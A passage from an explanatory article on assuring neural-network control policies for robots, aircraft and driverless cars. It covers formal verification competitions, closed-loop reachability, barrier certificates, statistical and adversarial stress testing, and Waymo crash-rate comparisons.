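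Tools automate this with branch-and-bound. They compute bounds for a region and discard the region if the bounds prove it safe. Otherwise, they split it and repeat on each part. They also try individual inputs in case one is a counterexample. If the network above subtracted 0.08 instead of 0.15, the bounds for the right-hand half would be [−0.08, 0.02]. Trying x = 1.1 would give y = 0.02, so the tool would stop and report that reading as a counterexample.

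Better bounds reduce the need to split. The interval bounds were too wide because they allowed h₁ and h₂ to reach 0.1 together, although one needs x = 1.1 and the other x = 0.9. Linear bounds keep the dependence on x. When z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 0.1)/2. Hence

h₁ ≤ (x − 0.9)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1.1 − x)/2

When the tool adds these, x cancels and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.1, so y is at most −0.05, which proves the claim without any split. α,β-CROWN combines such linear bounds with branch-and-bound. In tests on reinforcement learning policies, Marzari and colleagues found that bound propagation consistently beat exact constraint solvers as the number of properties grew.

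### Why the worst case is exponential

Splitting can require a great deal of computation. Halving the range of every input gives 32 parts for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² parts for one that takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. For large inputs, tools therefore tend to split on neurons, treating "z is negative" and "z is positive" as separate cases. This brings back the 2ⁿ combinations, though good bounds often fix the sign of z for most neurons before any splitting.

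No method can verify every ReLU network quickly unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-hard. One of the competition's problem sets shows why. Edoardo Manino designed it from logical puzzles known as 3-SAT, which ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". He turned each puzzle into a network with one input between 0 and 1 per variable. Half of the network evaluates the clauses, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The "unsafe" output occurs exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle, so a tool that could verify every such network quickly could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

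NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables. Difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. For another problem set, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote networks to make them harder to verify without changing their outputs. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems, while NeuralSAT, which Nguyen's group develops, solved 108.

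### What tools can prove about one decision

The competition had eight teams and 16 main problem sets in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It grew to eleven teams and 24 main problem sets in 2026. The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million weights, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Three tools also solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in under two minutes each. Earlier verifiers had run for days on some of these problems without solving them.

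The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Transformers, the architecture behind most recent vision-language-action models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Difficulty also depends on the size of X. Some properties of the 138-million-weight classifier allow only a single pixel to change. In a problem set about object recognition for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a small movement provides little assurance about a robot that bumps into a door frame.

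Cameras raise another difficulty, because nobody can specify every image a camera might record on a taxiway. To verify an aircraft taxiing controller, researchers joined it to a second network that generates runway images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 problems about this network. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from inputs within the stated ranges, but not real images it cannot produce.

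In the competition's problems, a simple search finds most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs take more work. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

Verification tools can contain bugs. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of safety is much harder to check. The competition accepts such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, ACT, reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved and got full marks for them, although it made ten errors elsewhere. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a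 separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. If an output lies very close to the boundary of Y, rounding can change whether it counts as unsafe.

Writing a verifier has become easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties.

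### Following the closed loop

To prove a property of whole episodes, engineers need equations for the machine and its surroundings as well as the network. Let s be the state, π(s) the action the policy chooses, and F the function that gives the next state. One step of the closed loop is then

g(s) = F(s, π(s))

A tool starts from a set S₀ of initial states and computes enclosures S₁, S₂ and so on, where each Sₜ₊₁ contains g(s) for every s in Sₜ. If none of the enclosures up to step T contains an unsafe state, no episode that starts in S₀ can become unsafe within T steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact sets is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers, so tools use enclosures that take less computation. In continuous time, the enclosures must also cover the motion between decisions.

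Each enclosure starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. For example, suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and a policy halves this offset at every step by moving the car by −0.5x. From a starting range of [−1, 1], the true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that treats the offset and the correction as unrelated adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After two steps its range is [−2.25, 2.25]. If the edge of the lane is 2 metres from the centre, the tool can no longer prove that the car stays in the lane, even though the car is converging on the centre.

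The shape used to enclose a set of states can also add error. When a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If that box is then rotated and enclosed in the same way, and so on for ten rotations in total, the final box is 32 times as wide as the original square, even though rotation doesn't change a shape's size. Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, attributes the rapidly compounding errors of early closed-loop tools to it.

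Tools can reduce these errors by keeping more information from step to step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) contrasts plain interval bounds with linear bounds that express later states in terms of the initial state and any disturbances. For the car, the linear bounds retain the fact that the correction is half the offset. The paper's method also splits the starting set, as branch-and-bound does for a single decision.

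Splitting suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Cutting each state variable into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to ease this problem by combining forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from a target set and computes the states that can lead to it.

### What tools can prove about whole episodes

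*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems in a separate competition for closed-loop tools. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than the largest networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The table shows selected results.

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result |
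|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proved by four tools in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Aeroplane keeping its attitude and course | 12 | 2 s | Counterexample from three tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proved by two tools, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved by four tools in 2 to 33 s |
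| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | Proved by one tool for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

A controller can be hard to verify even when the system has few state variables. The spacecraft has four and obeys linear equations, and simulations suggest that its controller works. But its speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target, and the enclosures computed by one tool, CORA, grew until they were useless. The pole-balancing controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and each can add some error. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each variable was reduced to 40% of its original size, leaving about 2.6% of the original starting volume.

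The quadrotor results varied widely with the method. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each of the six starting ranges was cut to a hundredth of its original width.

Developers can train a policy to be easier to verify. The controller for the robust version of the obstacle-avoiding robot was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3. An outside auditor who receives a finished policy doesn't have this option.

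Proofs also depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. In a collision-avoidance problem called VerticalCAS, a pilot can respond to each instruction with a range of accelerations. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verification tool CORA proved that no near-collision occurs if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration. In another problem, three tools proved a pendulum controller correct on the assumption that it updates its command every 0.05 seconds, while a fourth found a violation because it modeled the updates as continuous.

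Verification of whole episodes is progressing more slowly than verification of single decisions. The 2026 competition reused all 12 problems from 2025, and the four tools proved, refuted and left undecided essentially the same ones as before. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### Properties that depend on order and time

"Never collide" is the simplest kind of property over time. Others require something to happen, or to happen in a certain order. Engineers can express these in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The quadrotor, for instance, has to reach a certain altitude and stay there:

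eventually always (0.94 ≤ altitude ≤ 1.06)

The competition adds a five-second deadline. To prove that the machine reaches a goal by a given time, a tool must show that the entire enclosure for that time lies inside the goal.

For more complicated formulas, a tool first builds an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress through the task. It then analyses every combination of an automaton state and a state of the robot and its environment. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. If a delivery robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each possible set of rooms already visited. Marzari and colleagues consider this approach intractable for policies with many state variables or long tasks.

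### Certificates that cover all future time

Enclosures that follow an episode step by step cover a limited time. A barrier certificate can cover all future time by checking only one step. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(g(s)) ≤ 0 whenever B(s) ≤ 0

Every episode starts with B at or below zero, and the third condition ensures that B stays there after every step. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, where B would be positive. In continuous time, engineers can replace the third condition with dB/dt ≤ −λB for some positive constant λ, which also keeps B from rising above zero.

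For the car in its lane, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, where B is at most zero, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres out, where B is 1. If |x| is at most 1, the next offset is at most 0.5, so B is negative at the next step. This proves that the car never leaves the lane, whereas the interval bounds had failed by the second step.

A Lyapunov function establishes something different, that the machine settles at a target state s\*. It must satisfy

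V(s\*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other state

V(g(s)) < V(s) for every state other than s\*

V is like a height above the target, and it falls at every step. These conditions usually hold only near the target, so engineers look for a region V(s) ≤ c where they hold. If that region is closed and bounded and both V and g are continuous, every episode that starts there stays there and approaches s\*. For the car, V(x) = x² works, because halving x divides V by four.

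For a realistic policy, nobody can guess such a function by inspection, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. They must then prove that it satisfies the conditions everywhere in the region. Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the work of verification to the certificate rather than removing it. But each condition concerns at most one step, so researchers can combine the policy, the dynamics and the certificate into one network and check the conditions with the tools for single decisions.

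Those tools now handle small examples well. In the 2026 neural-network competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, proving 68 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any of the 68. The problems represented the quadrotor's dynamics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. Three tools solved all 12 problems about barrier-like safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, showing that six of the certificates held throughout the state space and that the other six did not.

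A counterexample to a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe, since a different certificate might work. Developers can use the counterexample to retrain the certificate and try again. They can also use a valid barrier certificate during operation to reject unsafe actions.

Policies with memory are harder to verify. A recurrent network's action depends partly on an internal state built up from earlier observations, and a proof must cover every internal state that can arise. Marzari and colleagues note that the usual enclosures of these states also include states that no sequence of observations could produce. A tool may then report a failure that can never occur, or be unable to prove that a safe policy is safe.

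### Accepting a small chance of error

When a full proof takes too long, researchers can settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Some tools sample observations from X and infer that unsafe outputs are rare. PT-LiRPA combines sampling with linear bounds to bound the probability of an unsafe action without assuming a particular model of sensor noise. Other methods sample whole episodes and bound the probability that the policy satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

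Approximate verification can take much less time than exact verification. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that try to map all the observations in X that lead to an unsafe output, which is more informative than finding one. For a collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. ε-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. PREMAP, which uses bounds, found 90.8% in 12.8 seconds with no error. Finding nine-tenths of the unsafe region may be enough for a developer deciding where to collect more training data, but not for a regulator who needs to know that no unsafe region remains.

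Sampling cannot exclude a small region of unsafe observations. SobolBox, another competition entry, sometimes reports that a network is safe after sampling and optimising its outputs. SobolBox's developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong. The organisers penalised two of its answers on a set of 21 problems about image generators.

A typical probabilistic guarantee might be that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.1% of the observations in X lead to an unsafe action. By the formula for clean episodes, 6,905 random samples without an unsafe action are enough to support this. But the 0.1% applies to the distribution the tool sampled from, and an adversary can target the observations that distribution leaves out. Even without an adversary, small risks add up over an episode. If a policy makes 1,000 decisions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being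 unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 63%.

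## The case for simulation and statistical testing

Testers can test the whole machine with only black-box access, though they do not try to cover every condition. Closed-loop proofs have so far covered only small controllers, in surroundings that engineers had described with equations. A test run can include the cameras, the software that detects pedestrians, the planner, the brakes and the delays between them. It can therefore reveal failures that arise between components, such as when a detector correctly identifies a pedestrian but too late for the vehicle to stop.

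Testing can also produce a rate, such as crashes per million miles. A regulator can compare that rate with human drivers' record, and an insurer can use it to set premiums. Neither can do much with a single counterexample, or with a proof about readings within a noise margin.

### How far a car would have to drive

The most direct way to measure a rate is to drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with this rate completes a mile without a death with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and n miles with probability Rⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that their car is no worse need Rⁿ to be 0.05 or less, so

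n = ln 0.05 / ln R ≈ 275 million miles

This is the 3/e rule applied to miles instead of episodes. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for two harder questions and for events more common than deaths.

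| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

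The figure of 8.8 billion miles follows from random variation in the number of deaths. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which at the benchmark rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Developers could soon learn something about crashes and injuries from test driving, but nothing useful about deaths. The human death rate used as the benchmark had also fallen from its 1994 level of 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation and scenario tests. They doubted that even these methods could establish whether the cars were safe before release.

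Carmakers' suppliers drew the same conclusion. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, cite a requirement of 6.62 billion test kilometres and call testing by distance driven infeasible. Most of those kilometres would also be uneventful.

### Testing by scenario

Scenario-based testing skips uneventful driving. Engineers describe a type of situation, list the quantities that can vary in it, and run many concrete versions in a simulator. Esen and Liao, who work for the car-parts maker Denso, did this for a car that parks itself. In their scenario, two pedestrians step out from between parked cars. The nearer one hides the other from the car's camera, and the hidden one walks into the car's path. The car must not hit anyone while it is moving.

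The operating conditions set the ranges from which a program picks values. One-way lanes are at least 3 metres wide and free of snow and ice, and the car moves at up to 2.8 metres per second. Other conditions cover lighting, weather and pedestrian density. A search tool then looks for the combinations of values that bring the car closest to an accident.

The simplest way to measure how much of the operating conditions such tests have covered is to reduce each quantity to a few values and count the combinations tested. With ten quantities and five values each, there are 9,765,625 combinations, which is too many to run in a detailed simulator. Testers can settle for pairwise coverage, where every value of each quantity appears at least once with every value of each other quantity. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each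 test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests cover them all.

Pairwise coverage would have helped with the walking robot that fell only under combined disturbances. It might still have missed the fall, because the adversary also chose when to apply each disturbance, and testers can easily leave timing off the list of factors to vary.

For continuous quantities, testers can report the largest gap between neighbouring tests. If they vary when the pedestrian steps out by half a second at a time, the parking car can travel up to 1.4 metres in that half second, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

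Another measure estimates how much real driving falls outside the catalogue of scenarios. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded encounters into types, and 50 of the types occur exactly once. A standard method, Good-Turing estimation, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The result depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters and where they recorded them.

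All these figures are relative to a list that somebody wrote. When Esen and Liao put an unfamiliar object such as an animal in the simulated car park, the car's detector usually failed to recognise it, because its training images contained no such objects. Tests from a catalogue without animals could reach 100% pairwise coverage without revealing this failure.

### Turning pass or fail into a margin

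Corso and colleagues divide testing into three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. Random testing can find a failure if failures are common. For rare failures, testers use falsification, which works much better when each run yields a numerical score rather than just a pass or fail.

Take a specification that a car must always stay at least 2 metres from the car in front. The safety margin of a run is

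ρ = minimum over time of (gap − 2 metres)

A negative margin means that the car broke the rule at some moment. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The car in front brakes to a standstill, and the tested car reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The outcome depends on how hard the front car brakes:

| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Final gap (m) | Margin ρ (m) | Result |
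|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7 | 14.7 | Pass |
| 6 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Pass |
| 7 | 5.2 | 3.2 | Pass |
| 8 | 1.7 | −0.3 | Fail |

A search program gets no guidance from the first three runs if it records only that they passed. The margins show that harder braking brings the car closer to failure, so the program increases the braking further. In a real test, the program adjusts many such quantities at once, often a whole sequence of movements by other cars.

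Testers can compute a margin for any specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic used for the quadrotor's altitude. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, list the rules. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger, "not" reverses the sign, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. For two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once, this gives

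ρ = minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate the margin in this formula. Suppose two aircraft pass 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, which gives a margin of 1,000. Another pair pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically, for a margin of 80. The search will treat the second encounter as far more dangerous, even though an aircraft flying at 400 feet per second covers 1,000 feet in 2.5 seconds, while one climbing at 25 feet per second needs more than three seconds to cover 80. Testers can rescale the variables if they know their ranges, or track a separate margin for each and let the program learn which to work on.

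Searches can also get stuck at a harmless near miss, where the margin rises in every direction even though a real failure lies further off. Scher and colleagues report that genetic algorithms and Bayesian optimisation have overcome this in some cases, but required more computation. Widely used tools such as S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI turn a specification into a margin and automatically search for a violation, but they do not estimate how probable a violation is.

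### Looking for the most likely failure

A falsification program is free to choose absurd conditions if they lower the margin. For the second task, testers need p(x), the probability density of each sequence of disturbances x, and look for

the x with the largest p(x) such that f(x) ∉ ψ

where f(x) ∉ ψ again means that the run breaks the specification. Corso and colleagues describe a simple way to search for it. Until the program finds a failure, it tries to lower the margin. After that, it scores each failure by its likelihood and looks for a likelier one.

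The most likely failure is often a series of moderate disturbances rather than one extreme disturbance. Suppose a gust pushes an aircraft sideways each second, gusts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a total push of 4σ over four seconds causes a collision. The density of a sequence of gusts is proportional to exp(−½ Σ xₜ²/σ²), so a single gust of 4σ has a relative density of e⁻⁸, while four gusts of σ have e⁻². The four moderate gusts are about 400 times as likely as the single large one, and an engineer who tests only extreme gusts will miss them.

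Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), uses reinforcement learning for this search. At every step the adversary picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. If the episode ends without a failure, the adversary also receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest total reward goes to the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

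They applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS. TCAS tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, treats the episode as a tree of possible disturbances and spends more runs on the branches that have scored well. It requires control of the simulator's random numbers but not access to its internal state. It found near mid-air collisions in encounters with one other aircraft and with several. It was much better than random testing at finding these events and at finding likely ones.

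In a later version, the researchers ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds. An aviation authority needs these cases when deciding whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X. Random testing seldom finds them because both systems handle most encounters.

The result depends on the model p(x). If it understates how often pilots respond late, the search will miss failures that involve late responses. The likelihood of a failure also doesn't show who caused it, which is why Kuutti and colleagues complained about crashes that pedestrians had caused. Testers can reduce this problem by penalising disturbances that break traffic rules. The probability of the most likely failure is a poor guide to the total failure rate, because thousands of less likely failures may add up to more.

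### Estimating a rare rate in simulation

Scher and colleagues argue that certification should be based on the probability of failure, since nobody is likely to build a robot that never fails. Importance sampling can estimate that probability with few runs, but only with a good guess about where the failures are.

Multilevel splitting uses the safety margin to break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so it needs no such guess. Testers run 1,000 random episodes and note the margin that the worst tenth fall below. They then generate 1,000 variations of those worst episodes, all below that margin, note the margin that the worst tenth of these fall below, and repeat until the margin reaches zero. If this takes six stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

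Each stage contributes a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, so six stages give 0.054 and a typical error of 23%. Random testing would need about 18.5 million episodes for the same precision, compared with 6,000. This is a best case, because variations on the same episodes resemble one another and carry less information than fresh ones. Scher and colleagues developed a related method that needs no tuning for each new problem, but it requires a known noise distribution that does not change with the robot's state.

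Traffic is harder, because other drivers make thousands of decisions in an episode and any of them might matter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers that behave like those in recorded traffic nearly all the time, but at selected moments make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the tested car. Importance weights correct the crash rate for the extra danger. Every altered decision multiplies the weight by another factor, so restricting the changes to a few moments keeps the weights from varying wildly.

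Ordinary reinforcement learning could not teach the simulated drivers when to act. If only five of an episode's 1,000 decisions affect whether a crash occurs, the training signal is mostly noise from the other 995. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones, which is why they call the method "dense". If every decision adds the same amount of independent noise, keeping five in 1,000 cuts the variance by a factor of 200.

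They reported that the trained drivers sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Speedups of that size would reduce RAND's 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. They also tested a real automated car on a motorway test track and an urban one, surrounded by simulated traffic. The test covered the car's decisions and mechanics but not its ability to detect other vehicles, because there were no real ones for its sensors to detect. The estimate also depends on the recorded traffic being typical and on the method recognising every critical moment.

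The same group has since built a test for outside assessors around this approach. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines a set of fixed scenarios, like a driving test, with a crash-rate estimate from simulated traffic. When the group tested Autoware Universe, a free driving system, it passed 6 of 14 scenarios and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary testing would have revealed such a high crash rate within a few thousand miles, so the speed-up matters most for cars that are nearly good enough.

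### Certifying a policy from samples alone

A buyer may only be able to send observations to a policy and see the actions it returns. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this situation. The test was designed with telephone networks in mind, where operators buy control software from several vendors who keep their designs secret.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or if it exceeds a set allowance of safety violations. Using both criteria prevents a policy from looking safe because it gives up early, or competent because it ignores the safety rules. The buyer first runs the policy without disturbances and rejects it if it fails too often. The buyer then repeats the test over a grid of noise levels, applied to the observations, the actions or both. The noise settings at which the policy passes form its certified operating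 conditions.

The certificate rests on the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of N episodes fail, the bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would occur only a fraction δ of the time:

P(at most k failures in N episodes, given p) = δ

With k = 0 this becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, the formula for clean episodes. GS and colleagues use 90% confidence and accept a policy if the bound is at most 5%. A buyer then needs 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail, or 2,275 if a hundred fail. For a grid of nine noise levels, the researchers divide δ by nine, which keeps the chance that any of the nine bounds is wrong below 10%.

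The tests covered policies for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and for a simple robot and a car that each had to reach a goal past hazards. Each of four algorithms trained one policy per task, and every test ran for 10,000 episodes. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which are standard, and their "Lagrangian" versions, which adjust a penalty for safety violations during training. Only two of the 12 policies passed when tested without noise. The table shows five of the 12.

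| Policy | Task not completed | Safety allowance exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Four-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Simple robot, PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
| Simple robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |

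A buyer who checked only task completion would have accepted the policy in the top row, which exceeded its safety allowance in nearly every episode.

Noise in the observations did far more damage than noise in the actions. With Gaussian noise at the 5% level, the simple robot's TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 38.9% of episodes when the noise affected its observations and 3.1% when it affected its actions. With an "adversarial" disturbance of its observations at the 6% level, the failure rate was 2.9%, no higher than without any disturbance. This attack did less harm than random noise, so it was either weak or on a different scale, and these results are little evidence of how the policy would fare against a determined adversary.

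Results near the threshold are unstable. The car policy failed the test without noise, with a bound of 5.1%, and passed when the researchers added noise to its actions, with a bound of 4.9%. The noise almost certainly did not help, because the failure rates were 4.6% and 4.4%, a difference well within chance for 10,000 episodes. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with few episodes and adding more while a pass still looks possible. But a buyer who keeps checking and stops at the first pass will accept bad policies more often than the stated 10%, unless the bound allows for repeated checks.

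The researchers also give a lower limit on the average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality. It subtracts

(b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

from the measured average, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible totals. Their figures imply a range of 20,000, so the deduction is 300 points even after 10,000 episodes. For the four-legged robot this lowers 2,881 to 2,581, which is informative. The simple robot averages 21.7, and a guarantee of at least −278 is useless.

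The specification matters as much as the statistics. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a limit of 25 on the average safety cost, but the test allowed 100 per episode. If the test allows only 25, the average bound for the four-legged robot across the nine adversarial settings rises from 3% to 80%. A 5% failure rate is far too high for a car. To certify a rate of one in 100,000 on the same grid, a buyer would need about 450,000 failure-free episodes at each noise level. GS and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure on a real machine.

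### What driverless fleets have shown

The strongest statistical evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers. Waymo operates driverless taxis in five US urban areas and publishes an ongoing comparison with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
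| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures count every crash regardless of fault. The last row is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, just under nine crashes, would be a reduction of about 85%.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two comparisons do not include this correction.

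An independent study supports the company's conclusion. For *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, read the descriptions in 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and picked out the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The comparison covered 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. They also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, a difference that is harder to attribute to other people's caution.

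The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on few miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. It also argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can crash less often than average and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers too, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover.

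Analysts are also concerned that Waymo's record comes entirely from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo adds that its current cities get no appreciable snow. The IIHS researchers limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied and warn that reading crash descriptions one by one will become impossible as fleets grow. IIHS calls for better federal data in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

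As of June 2026, Waymo's 271.3 million miles fell slightly short of RAND's minimum for evidence on deaths alone, which is 275 million miles driven without a single death. Waymo's comparison also does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The company now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers 275 million miles in 16 months, a distance RAND expected to take a hundred test cars 12.5 years. But Waymo changed its software during those 271.3 million miles, so the total combines results from different versions.

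All this evidence came after release, from miles driven among the public. If the crash rate had been bad, the public would have suffered the crashes that revealed it. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, on the basis of a safety case, and later uses the crash record to check whether that decision was right.

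## The case for runtime safeguards and safety cases

Audits, proofs and tests all examine a policy before release and cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The policy will face others after release. Topcu and colleagues observe that an autonomous system's surroundings change over time, sometimes abruptly, and may contain adversaries, so no assurance argument holds permanently.

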